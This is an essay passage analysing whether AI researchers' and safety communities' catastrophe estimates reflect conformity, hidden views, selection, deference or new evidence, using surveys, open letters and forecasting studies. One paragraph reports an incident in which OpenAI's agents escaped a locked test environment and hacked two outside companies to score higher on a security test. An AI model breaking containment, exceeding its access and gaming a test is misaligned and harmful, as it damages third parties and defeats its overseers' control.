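A far larger group signed "Pacing the Frontier", which appeared on 28 July 2026. The signatories, who work for the leading AI companies, asked the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever becomes necessary. The GitHub user akrolsmir saved a copy of the list that evening, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. About 47% worked at Anthropic, 29% at OpenAI, 17% at Google and 5% at Meta. Nolan reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) that the total had passed 1,200 by the next day, and Willison (2026) reported 1,324 signatories on 2 August.

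Several of the 70 people who left comments wrote about common knowledge. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines and a co-founder of OpenAI, said he signed because the statement would help establish it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought coordination would become possible once people in China, the US and the various companies saw that the others wanted to slow down too. Earlier in 2026, staff at Google and OpenAI made a similar argument in a letter about military uses of AI. They wrote that the government's attempt to divide the companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*.

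The signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" don't all think AI is about to cause a catastrophe. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic wrote that he didn't believe the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer, a scientist at Google, warned that slowing AI down could do more harm than good, but signed because he wanted any such attempt to be planned in advance. Nate Kratzer at Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely. David Clyde, who works on training models at OpenAI, said he was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. At least one of these four, and probably three, did not have a high p(doom).

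### Explanations that don't involve conformity

The public record shows that AI researchers have become much more willing to talk about catastrophe since 2022. If they were already worried before then, conformity pressure would be a good explanation for their earlier silence, but some other explanations fit parts of the evidence better.

People may have spoken up because new evidence had changed their minds. Hinton says that he changed his. On 21 July 2026, a week before the staff letter, OpenAI revealed that its own AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs, to score higher on a security test. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and said that it had made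 OpenAI pause its own training. Walker Smith, a data engineer at Meta, cited the breach in his comment on the letter. Other signatories pointed to the speed of progress, including one at Anthropic who had written his own code a year earlier and now leaves it to the company's model, Claude.

This explanation fits the field as a whole less well in 2023, though. In the AI Impacts surveys, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the last two surveys, and respondents brought forward their date for machines that outperform people at every task by 13 years. They plainly treated the new systems as evidence about timing, yet their anonymous concern, by this measure, hardly changed in a year when publicly voiced concern rose sharply.

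That is the best evidence for the conformity reading, but it is not conclusive. People who aren't sure tend to pick round numbers such as 5%, so many researchers could have become more worried without moving the median. The people who signed the 2023 statement were also not typical of those who filled in the survey. And a researcher who had thought "about 5%" since 2016 and never mentioned it may never have been asked.

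If worried researchers are more likely to answer surveys, non-response bias explains part of the apparent gap between private and public opinion. With response rates of 5% and 15%, the effect could be large. A constant bias would not affect the trend, though, so the bias would have to change over time to explain why the AI Impacts median stayed the same. Non-response can't explain the letters, because people sign them deliberately, although a list of 1,324 signatories gives no information about colleagues who read the letter and decided not to sign.

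**Sincere scepticism.** In the NLP survey, which itself put no social pressure on respondents, 64% of those who took a side rejected the catastrophe statement. Half of the respondents in 2023 put the chance of extinction at 5% or less. So a machine learning researcher who says in public that the danger is small is probably saying what she thinks, and what most of her colleagues think. Someone anxious to fit in would not put the risk at zero, as LeCun does, after both colleagues who shared his Turing Award signed the statement in 2023. Where researchers did hide concern, it must mostly have been concern about a small chance of something terrible.

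In some places the pressure has probably reversed and now favors voicing concern. The blogger thezvi reports in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* that the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientist of OpenAI signed the 2026 letter, and that OpenAI endorsed it as a company. Three quarters of the first-day signatories worked for one of these two companies. An employee of either who thought the subject overblown would have had some reason to sign and little reason to argue.

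A wish to please a boss or colleagues doesn't easily explain the 267 anonymous signatures, because they couldn't see who had signed. These people presumably meant what they signed but saw some disadvantage in saying so under their own names, even with senior figures at the top of the list. Some may have feared disapproval at work, and others may have disliked the thought of journalists or strangers on the internet looking them up. If about a quarter of the people who signed a fairly mild letter preferred not to be named, it seems likely that others agreed with it and didn't sign at all.

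The conformity explanation has some support for the years before 2023, mainly from the flat medians and Hendrycks's account, but the accurate guesses of 2022 are a counterexample. By 2026, both new evidence and a change in the direction of the pressure seem to be affecting the estimates people voice, and there is no anonymous survey of the companies' staff from before the July breach that could separate the two effects.

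### Asking for the guesses again

Researchers could do much better by repeating what Michael and colleagues did once. Each year they would ask people to give their own estimate of the risk anonymously and to guess their colleagues' median answer. AI Impacts already repeats nearly identical questions, so it would only need to add one. The two numbers should change differently depending on which explanation is right.

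| Explanation | People's own answers | Their guesses about colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Researchers hid their concern and then began to voice it | Stay about the same | Start too low, then rise to meet the answers |
| New evidence changed their minds | Rise | Rise as well, probably a little later |
| Worried people respond more often | Too high, and fall when more people respond | Lower than the answers, if respondents know their field |
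| Scepticism is sincere | Low and steady | Close to the answers |
| People now feel pressure to voice concern | Lower than what people say in public | Rise above the answers |

A single survey can't distinguish between the first three rows. Suppose respondents put the risk at 5% and guess that their colleagues will say 2%. Their colleagues may be hiding their concern. The respondents may all have changed their minds last month without yet noticing that others did too. Or they may be an unusually worried group who are right about everyone else. If they had changed their minds, their answers in an earlier survey would have been below 5%. A later survey wouldn't show this, because the answers would stay at 5% while the guesses rose, whether people had been hiding their concern or had only just become concerned. To find out whether the respondents are an unusually worried group, the organisers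 could follow up with a random sample of the people who didn't reply and see whether their answers are lower.

The 2022 figures for catastrophe, 36% and 37%, fit the fourth row best. They were measured once, in one part of the field, before the events that changed the public discussion. They concern whether a catastrophe is plausible, not how likely it is.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). Every month it surveys a panel that includes AI scientists, people in industry, economists and skilled forecasters (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Because the same panel answers repeatedly, a change in the results is less likely to come from a change in who responds. In a later round, the institute asked for the probability that AI directly causes a catastrophe that kills more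 than 10% of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

Some LEAP questions also ask panellists to predict the panel's answers. The average expert expected 23% of panellists to say, in 2030, that progress in AI had been close to a "rapid" scenario. The Forecasting Research Institute's report first presented this 23% as the probability of the scenario itself, and corrected it after a reader pointed out the difference, according to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*. An expert can be certain that rapid progress is coming and still expect only a quarter of the panel to say in 2030 that it has happened.

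The institute publishes highlights from its regular survey rounds, so panellists can look up what the others said last time. Their guesses about each other's answers will then become more accurate, and a gap caused by people hiding their views would close even if they kept hiding them. To avoid this, the organisers could collect each year's guesses before releasing the previous year's answers, or ask a new random sample of researchers who haven't seen any results.

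## Risk estimates in AI safety communities

A machine learning researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 30% is well above the median for her field. In three overlapping groups, 30% is an ordinary answer, and a person who says 1% has to explain why. Rationalists gather around LessWrong, a forum about reasoning well that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers, and many of them decided to work on AI. Alignment researchers study how to make AI systems do what people intend, and many of them came from the other two groups.

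### A small, talkative world

People in these groups read the same forums, go to the same conferences and often know each other personally. Katja Grace, who led the AI Impacts survey, gave an example in *Will AI end everything?*, a talk to effective altruists. On her first day in America, in 2008, she stayed with Anna Salamon, a stranger who had agreed to look after her. Salamon told her to stop what she was doing and work on AI risk. Grace wasn't convinced, but she said she would think about it, and she still was years later.

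Members of these communities like to put numbers on their beliefs, partly so that they can check later who was right. "What's your p(doom)?" became a half-joking question among them, and newspapers picked it up in 2023. Members also share "timelines", forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people. In *Enough about AI timelines*, the leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to AI development, complains that people keep discussing timelines because they want to have the "right" answer and because it feels like a game. If a community treats one answer as right long before anybody can check it, people can win approval by giving that answer whether or not it is true.

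In 2021 Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, sent two questions to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk, and 44 replied. The median estimates were a 20% chance that too little technical safety research would make the future drastically worse than it could have been, and a 30% chance that this would happen because AI systems didn't do what the people deploying them intended. Those figures are several times the 5% typical of machine learning researchers, though the questions cover more outcomes than extinction. Individual answers ranged from almost nothing to near certainty, so any pressure to conform did not produce a single shared estimate.

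### Claims that the circle pushes estimates up

The best-known accusation from inside the community came from Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, in her 2019 essay "The AI Timelines Scam". She argued that predicting human-level AI soon brings people money, attention and influence, so such predictions spread whether or not the evidence supports them. She was especially suspicious of organisations that said human-level AI was probably coming soon but kept many of their reasons secret because, they said, publishing them would bring it sooner. Outsiders can't check such a claim, so they can only decide whether to trust the person making it.

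Her critics on LessWrong replied that one could write an equally convincing list of biases in favour of long timelines. They argued that most AI professionals in 2019 thought long timelines sounded more scientific and worried that, after the hype, the field would lose its funding when the bubble burst. One critic also defended the secrecy, arguing that scientists in the 1930s who suspected nuclear weapons were possible had good reason not to explain why in public. Six years later, a participant in the original discussion said they had badly underestimated how much AI would matter in practice, and that the people hyping it had been right about the direction.

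Taylor may still have been right about the pressure, since people can be rewarded for saying "soon" even when "soon" is roughly right. But we can't infer much about the truth from a bias in one direction unless we also know how large the opposing biases are.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster and effective altruist, explained in a 2023 post why he was uneasy about very high estimates, such as an 80% chance of doom by 2070. One reason was that more people look for arguments that AI is dangerous than for arguments that it isn't. If there were ten good arguments on each side, but fifty people spent their careers looking for arguments for danger and two looked for arguments against it at weekends, a newcomer might hear nine for and three against. Her estimate would then be too high, even if everyone she talked to was honest and she weighed what she heard correctly. Sempere also distrusted long chains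 of reasoning built from vague concepts, and thought the community had problems with how it formed beliefs. He still considered the risk important.

*On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*, a harsher critique, calls the people most vocal about near-term AGI "insular, intolerant of disagreement" and closed to even gentle criticism. It says they are more like a subculture than a scientific community. This is one person's impression, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, where many of the people it describes would read it.

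### Saying less to outsiders

Other insiders complain about the opposite distortion. In October 2023 Leahy and Alfour, in *Lying is Cowardice, not Strategy*, accused much of the AI safety community of hiding its real views from politicians and the public. They had met many people who thought a saner world would stop all progress towards AGI, but who publicly backed milder policies to seem reasonable. These included responsible scaling policies, under which a company promises to add safeguards as its models become more capable. Because these people kept quiet, politicians told Leahy and Alfour that only a minority supported a halt, even among safety researchers.

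This applies Kuran's argument about preference falsification to a few hundred people. Each person who softens her stated view makes the frank ones look more extreme, which makes it harder to be frank. Leahy and Alfour tell readers who feel trapped by the Overton window, the range of opinions people can voice without seeming extreme, that they themselves make up that window.

Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher they criticised by name, replied that he had never hidden his views about the dangers of AI or the advantages of going more slowly. Ryan Greenblatt, who disclosed that he was friendly with many of the criticised groups, doubted that they held the belief they were accused of hiding, and gave some rough numbers of his own to support this.

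| What happens | Greenblatt's p(doom) |
| --- | --- |
| No particular policy assumed | 35% |
| The US president orders a pause in scaling up AI in 2024 | 25% |
| A good regulator enforces strict safety rules from 2024 | 5% |
| Strong international agreement to pause all AI progress for ten years or more | 3% |

Someone with these estimates could be very worried and still sincerely prefer regulation to a simple pause. To others, she would look just like someone who wanted a pause but was afraid to say so.

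Leahy is one of the best-known advocates of stopping AI development, so people who tell him in private that it should stop may be exaggerating to please him, rather than understating their views everywhere else. Because people may adjust what they say to suit the listener, a private conversation is weaker evidence of what someone thinks than an anonymous answer would be.

The most detailed account of how this works came in a comment by Eli Tyre, who had talked to effective altruists working on AI policy while he was evaluating grants. He thought many of them were more afraid of AI systems taking over than of terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. By his account, they believed what they told officials about the weapons, but they left out takeover because officials would find the weapons easier to take seriously.

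Tyre also described pressure on newcomers. Established policy people worried that an amateur who talked about science-fiction scenarios in a congressional office would discredit everyone who later proposed something similar. He guessed that this made people in the field say much the same things, and he heard second-hand of one person in Washington who lost standing after speaking openly about an AI takeover. But someone at another organisation told him they wanted a new advocacy group to make its own case, without coordinating its message with theirs.

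If Tyre is right, conformity pressure inside a worried community can lower the estimates people voice. At a party with friends who put the risk at 50%, a staffer might give a higher estimate than she believes, while in a senator's office she might give none.

A policy adviser who keeps quiet about her AI risk estimate at the office may do so partly for reasons other than conformity. Kuran's 1989 model leaves out what people gain from the outcome itself, but an adviser can sometimes change a law. If she talks about biological weapons instead because she expects that to get a bill passed, she might do the same even if she didn't care what anyone thought of her. Listeners would be misled whether she was conforming or trying to pass a bill, but teaching her to ignore disapproval would change what she says only if disapproval was the reason.

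Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, thinks the calculation is usually wrong. In MIRI's *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he describes a dinner with an elected official at which he urged the other guests to speak their minds. The boldest concern anyone raised was that future AIs might help Iran make nuclear material. The official replied that he was much more worried about superintelligence wiping out humanity, perhaps starting within three years, so he already held the opinion the guests had been keeping from him.

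Soares's other evidence came from responses to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Before it came out, they asked roughly seven national security professionals to comment, and five gave strong praise. He admits that most elected officials and most people who work in AI declined to comment. Some members of Congress praised the book privately, but none would endorse it in public. The difference could be preference falsification, or they might have been polite in private to an author who had sent them his book.

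Soares also disagreed with a friend who had helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that more or less required AI companies to file annual safety reports. The governor vetoed it. The friend thought a slightly weaker bill might have passed. Soares thought the bill was too weak to be believable, since nobody who expected everyone to die would ask for annual reports. Both thought the veto supported what they already believed, and Soares says it couldn't settle the question.

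According to *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a former employee of Leahy's company, Conjecture, used to make very similar complaints, but became more sympathetic to people who work with the government after she moved to Washington. She still agreed that people who don't state their full beliefs make it harder for everyone else to be honest.

People also dispute what counts as lying. Some readers objected that an omission isn't a lie, and *On Lies and Liars*, a follow-up to Leahy and Alfour's post, tries to answer them. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, raised a disputed case in reply to Tyre. At a Senate hearing, Senator Gary Peters asked Jason Matheny, the head of the think tank RAND, what risk AGI posed and how likely it was to matter soon. Matheny said he didn't know, called it a really difficult question, and listed some useful precautions. Habryka thought this misrepresented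 Matheny's beliefs as he understood them. Another commenter thought it was a stretch to call "I don't know" a lie. Matheny may not have known, and nobody in the discussion had a private estimate of his to compare with his testimony.

### How far people moved when they argued

The Forecasting Research Institute has twice had people with very different estimates argue at length. The first time was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. About half were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in short-term forecasting tournaments, and the rest were experts on particular risks.

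According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), participants first made forecasts alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions within their own groups. Finally, the organisers merged the groups, and everyone debated again and submitted new individual forecasts. Participants typically spent dozens of hours on this, and the organisers rewarded both accuracy and persuasiveness. Superforecasters and experts still disagreed substantially at the end.

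The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes another attempt, with a smaller group, in April and May 2023. Eleven "sceptics", nine of them superforecasters, spent eight weeks working with eleven "concerned" experts on the question of whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse that lasts at least a million years.

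| | Sceptics | Concerned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median estimate at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median estimate at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Expect AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant tasks by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year in which AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The concerned group's median fell by 5 percentage points and the sceptics' rose by 0.02, in each case a fifth of the group's starting median. Not all of this change came from the arguments. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

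Each side could summarise the other's case well, but they disagreed about where to start. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that less intelligent species often die out when a more intelligent one arrives, as large mammals did on most continents after humans arrived.

Much of the disagreement was also about timing. The sceptics put the chance of a very bad outcome within the next thousand years at 30%, and the concerned group put it at 40%. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and a severe fall in wellbeing. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice organisation that grew out of effective altruism, led with this finding in *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024). Two people who give a p(doom) without a date can seem to agree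 when their estimates for this century differ by a factor of more than a hundred.

The organisers recruited the concerned group through referrals from staff at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds a great deal of AI safety work and paid for this study, and from other effective altruists. A participant who had privately become less worried might have hesitated to say so in front of people from the same circle. But she might also have felt pressure from the eleven sceptics, who put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group.

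The institute looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates a lot. For both groups, one of the most informative questions was whether their own peers would change their minds. The organisers thought this was more likely informational than normative influence, because if people whose reasoning you trust become much more worried, they have probably learned something. The organisers couldn't rule out that participants would just follow their friends, and left that question for future work.

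Some short-term forecasts from the 2022 tournament can now be checked. On 38 questions that could be settled by mid-2025, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. Both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so, according to the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The superforecasters, who gave lower estimates of the risk, therefore had no advantage in predicting AI progress. This is only modest support for the high estimates, because someone can be right that AI will improve quickly and wrong that it will kill everyone.

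### Four reasons people give similar numbers

Suppose a newcomer says 30%, and so do most of the people around her. Four different things could have happened.

| Cause | What happened to her | What would show it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Selection | She already thought 30%, which is why she joined | New members have high estimates on their first day, and people who leave have lower ones |
| Deference | She trusts people who say 30% and adopted their number | Her estimate follows theirs even when she hears no new argument |
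| Shared evidence | She read the same arguments as the others and drew the same conclusion | Outsiders who study the same material reach similar numbers |
| Falsification | She privately thinks 10% and says 30% | Her answer changes when nobody can trace it to her |

Only falsification involves a gap between her private and voiced estimates. An anonymous survey can detect that gap, but it can't distinguish the other three from one another.

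Selection can make a group's average risk estimate much higher without anybody changing their mind. Suppose 1,000 people read an essay about AI, and 100 of them then put the risk at 30% while 900 put it at 2%, so the average is about 5%. If one in five of the worried readers joins a local discussion group, and one in a hundred of the others does, the group will have 20 members who say 30% and nine who say 2%. Its average will be 21%, more than four times the average among all the readers, even though every member is sincere and has thought independently.

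A survey at a Harvard University event in March 2026 suggests that both selection and persuasion were at work. The event included a talk, a two-sided conversation and a question session about Soares and Yudkowsky's book, and 89 attendees answered the same questions before and after it (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026)). Their median estimate of the chance that unimpeded AI development would lead to extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%. The audience was already far more worried than the public or most experts before the event.

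Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the self-described experts raised their estimates, and 20% lowered them. This is what we would expect if the talk mostly supplied arguments, because the experts would have heard them before. But newcomers also have less reason to trust their own judgement, so the mood of the audience could have affected them more. An experimenter could separate these explanations by showing some newcomers a recording alone and comparing them with people who attended the talk.

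A similar design would measure deference. The organisers of an introductory course could give all the students the same readings, but show only half of them, chosen at random, the risk estimates of several well-known researchers. If the students who saw those estimates gave an average of 25% and the rest gave 12%, seeing the estimates would have raised the average by 13 percentage points.

The adversarial collaboration is evidence against the version of the shared-evidence explanation in which the arguments alone are enough to produce an estimate of 20%. Sceptics who had studied the arguments for 80 hours moved only from 0.10% to 0.12%. But the organisers had chosen people who disagreed strongly, so these sceptics may have been unusually hard to persuade. Among ordinary machine learning researchers, those who knew the fewest safety arguments were the least worried, which fits either shared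 evidence or selection.

Falsification is the easiest of the four to test, but nobody seems to have tested it in these communities. Conference organisers could randomly assign half the participants to write their estimates on unmarked slips of paper and the other half to say theirs aloud at a table of ten. If the spoken estimates were higher than the written ones, this would suggest that social pressure raises the estimates people voice. If the same participants then gave estimates lower than the written ones in a mock briefing for a politician, this would suggest that social pressure can also lower them.

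### Ten estimates with the information of three

Deference and falsification mislead a listener in the same way if the listener judges a claim by how many people voice it. Suppose ten people at a dinner all say that an AI catastrophe is likely. Three have studied the question independently. The other seven are repeating what one of those three told them, and would have repeated it whatever it was. The listener has heard ten statements but has only three people's worth of information.

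Suppose that each independent judgement doubles the odds we assign to a catastrophe, like a red marble in the urn game.

| What the listener assumes | Odds multiplied by | If she started at 5% | If she started at 50% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All ten are independent | 1,024 | 98% | 99.9% |
| Three are independent | 8 | 30% | 89% |

A listener who started at 5% should end at 30%, but if she counts everyone's opinion as independent evidence, she will end up almost certain. The same mistake would lead her to underestimate the risk in a department where ten people call it negligible after hearing that from the same three professors.

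Averaging numbers has a less dramatic effect, but it can still mislead. Suppose ten people give estimates, but only three of the estimates are independent. Those three are 10%, 20% and 60%, which average 30%. The person who says 60% is the most famous, so five of the other seven people repeat her figure, and one repeats each of the others. The average of all ten is 42%. If the three independent estimates are equally reliable, the average of all ten is less accurate than the average of the three, with the same expected error as an average of about 2.3 independent estimates. So a listener needs to know who copied whom to get all the accuracy of the three estimates.

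Real deference is rarely this complete. The seven may have listened to several people and followed the one whose reasons held up best, in which case their choice adds some information. The three may also have overlapping reasons, for example if they all got their main argument from the same book, and then the dinner provides less information than three independent estimates would.

Effective altruists have discussed this problem for years. In a 2021 post called "Independent impressions", Michael Aird recommended that people keep track of both what they would believe if they ignored other people's opinions and what they believe after taking those opinions into account. Someone could then say, "Based on the arguments alone I'd say 10%, but I say 25% because people I trust give higher estimates." A listener who has already taken those people's views into account would use the 10%. Giving both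 numbers takes only a few seconds, but admitting to 10% would take some courage if one's friends find it naive.

### Reasons to doubt that the pressure is strong

Members of these communities disagree openly, and often rudely, about AI risk. In the replies under *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger*, Soares mentions "turf wars" over whether the chance that AI kills everyone is above 90% or only about 25%. Another commenter objects to his advice to talk about the danger as though it were obvious, arguing that listeners who find it contentious will think the speaker hasn't understood them. Others deny that anybody who has thought about AI holds back because of a dispute between 25% and 90%.

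Yet 25% and 90% are both very high by the standards of other fields. Friends can argue fiercely within a range and still make it uncomfortable for anyone to go outside it. When Soares said that hardly anyone who had studied the issue thought the chance of danger was really small, a reader mentioned Quintin Pope, a researcher who, as the reader remembered it, had put his p(doom) at around 1% before leaving LessWrong. Soares answered that he had allowed for exceptions. The exchange doesn't show why Pope left, but whenever a sceptic leaves, for whatever reason, the people who remain agree with each other a little more.

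Critics of AI risk arguments are sometimes rewarded. In 2023 Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest on AI risk, and one of the two first prizes, worth $50,000, went to Pope for an attack on a well-known argument that alignment will suddenly fail. When the blogger titotal published a long critique of the forecasting model behind AI 2027, a widely read scenario of very rapid AI progress, a commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum called titotal's critiques of the movement "routinely first-rate". Academic fields rarely pay their critics this well. But a junior employee at a safety organisation who says over lunch that the whole problem is overblown may not be received as well as someone who makes a careful technical objection, and her job might depend on people believing otherwise.

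The last objection is that, for many years, anyone who said AI might kill everyone faced ridicule. Tyre's comment recalls Yudkowsky's longstanding reputation as a "kooky guy". By Mohseni and Williams's reasoning about lone dissenters, the early members' estimates therefore deserve extra weight. But this applies mainly to the earliest members. By 2023, a student who joined one of these groups could find hundreds of others who shared her fears, along with jobs, funding and a social life. The outside world's opinion mattered less to her, as it does to people in the middle of Heydari Fard's clusters. Some early believers may also have enjoyed holding unpopular opinions, in which case their dissent should count for less.
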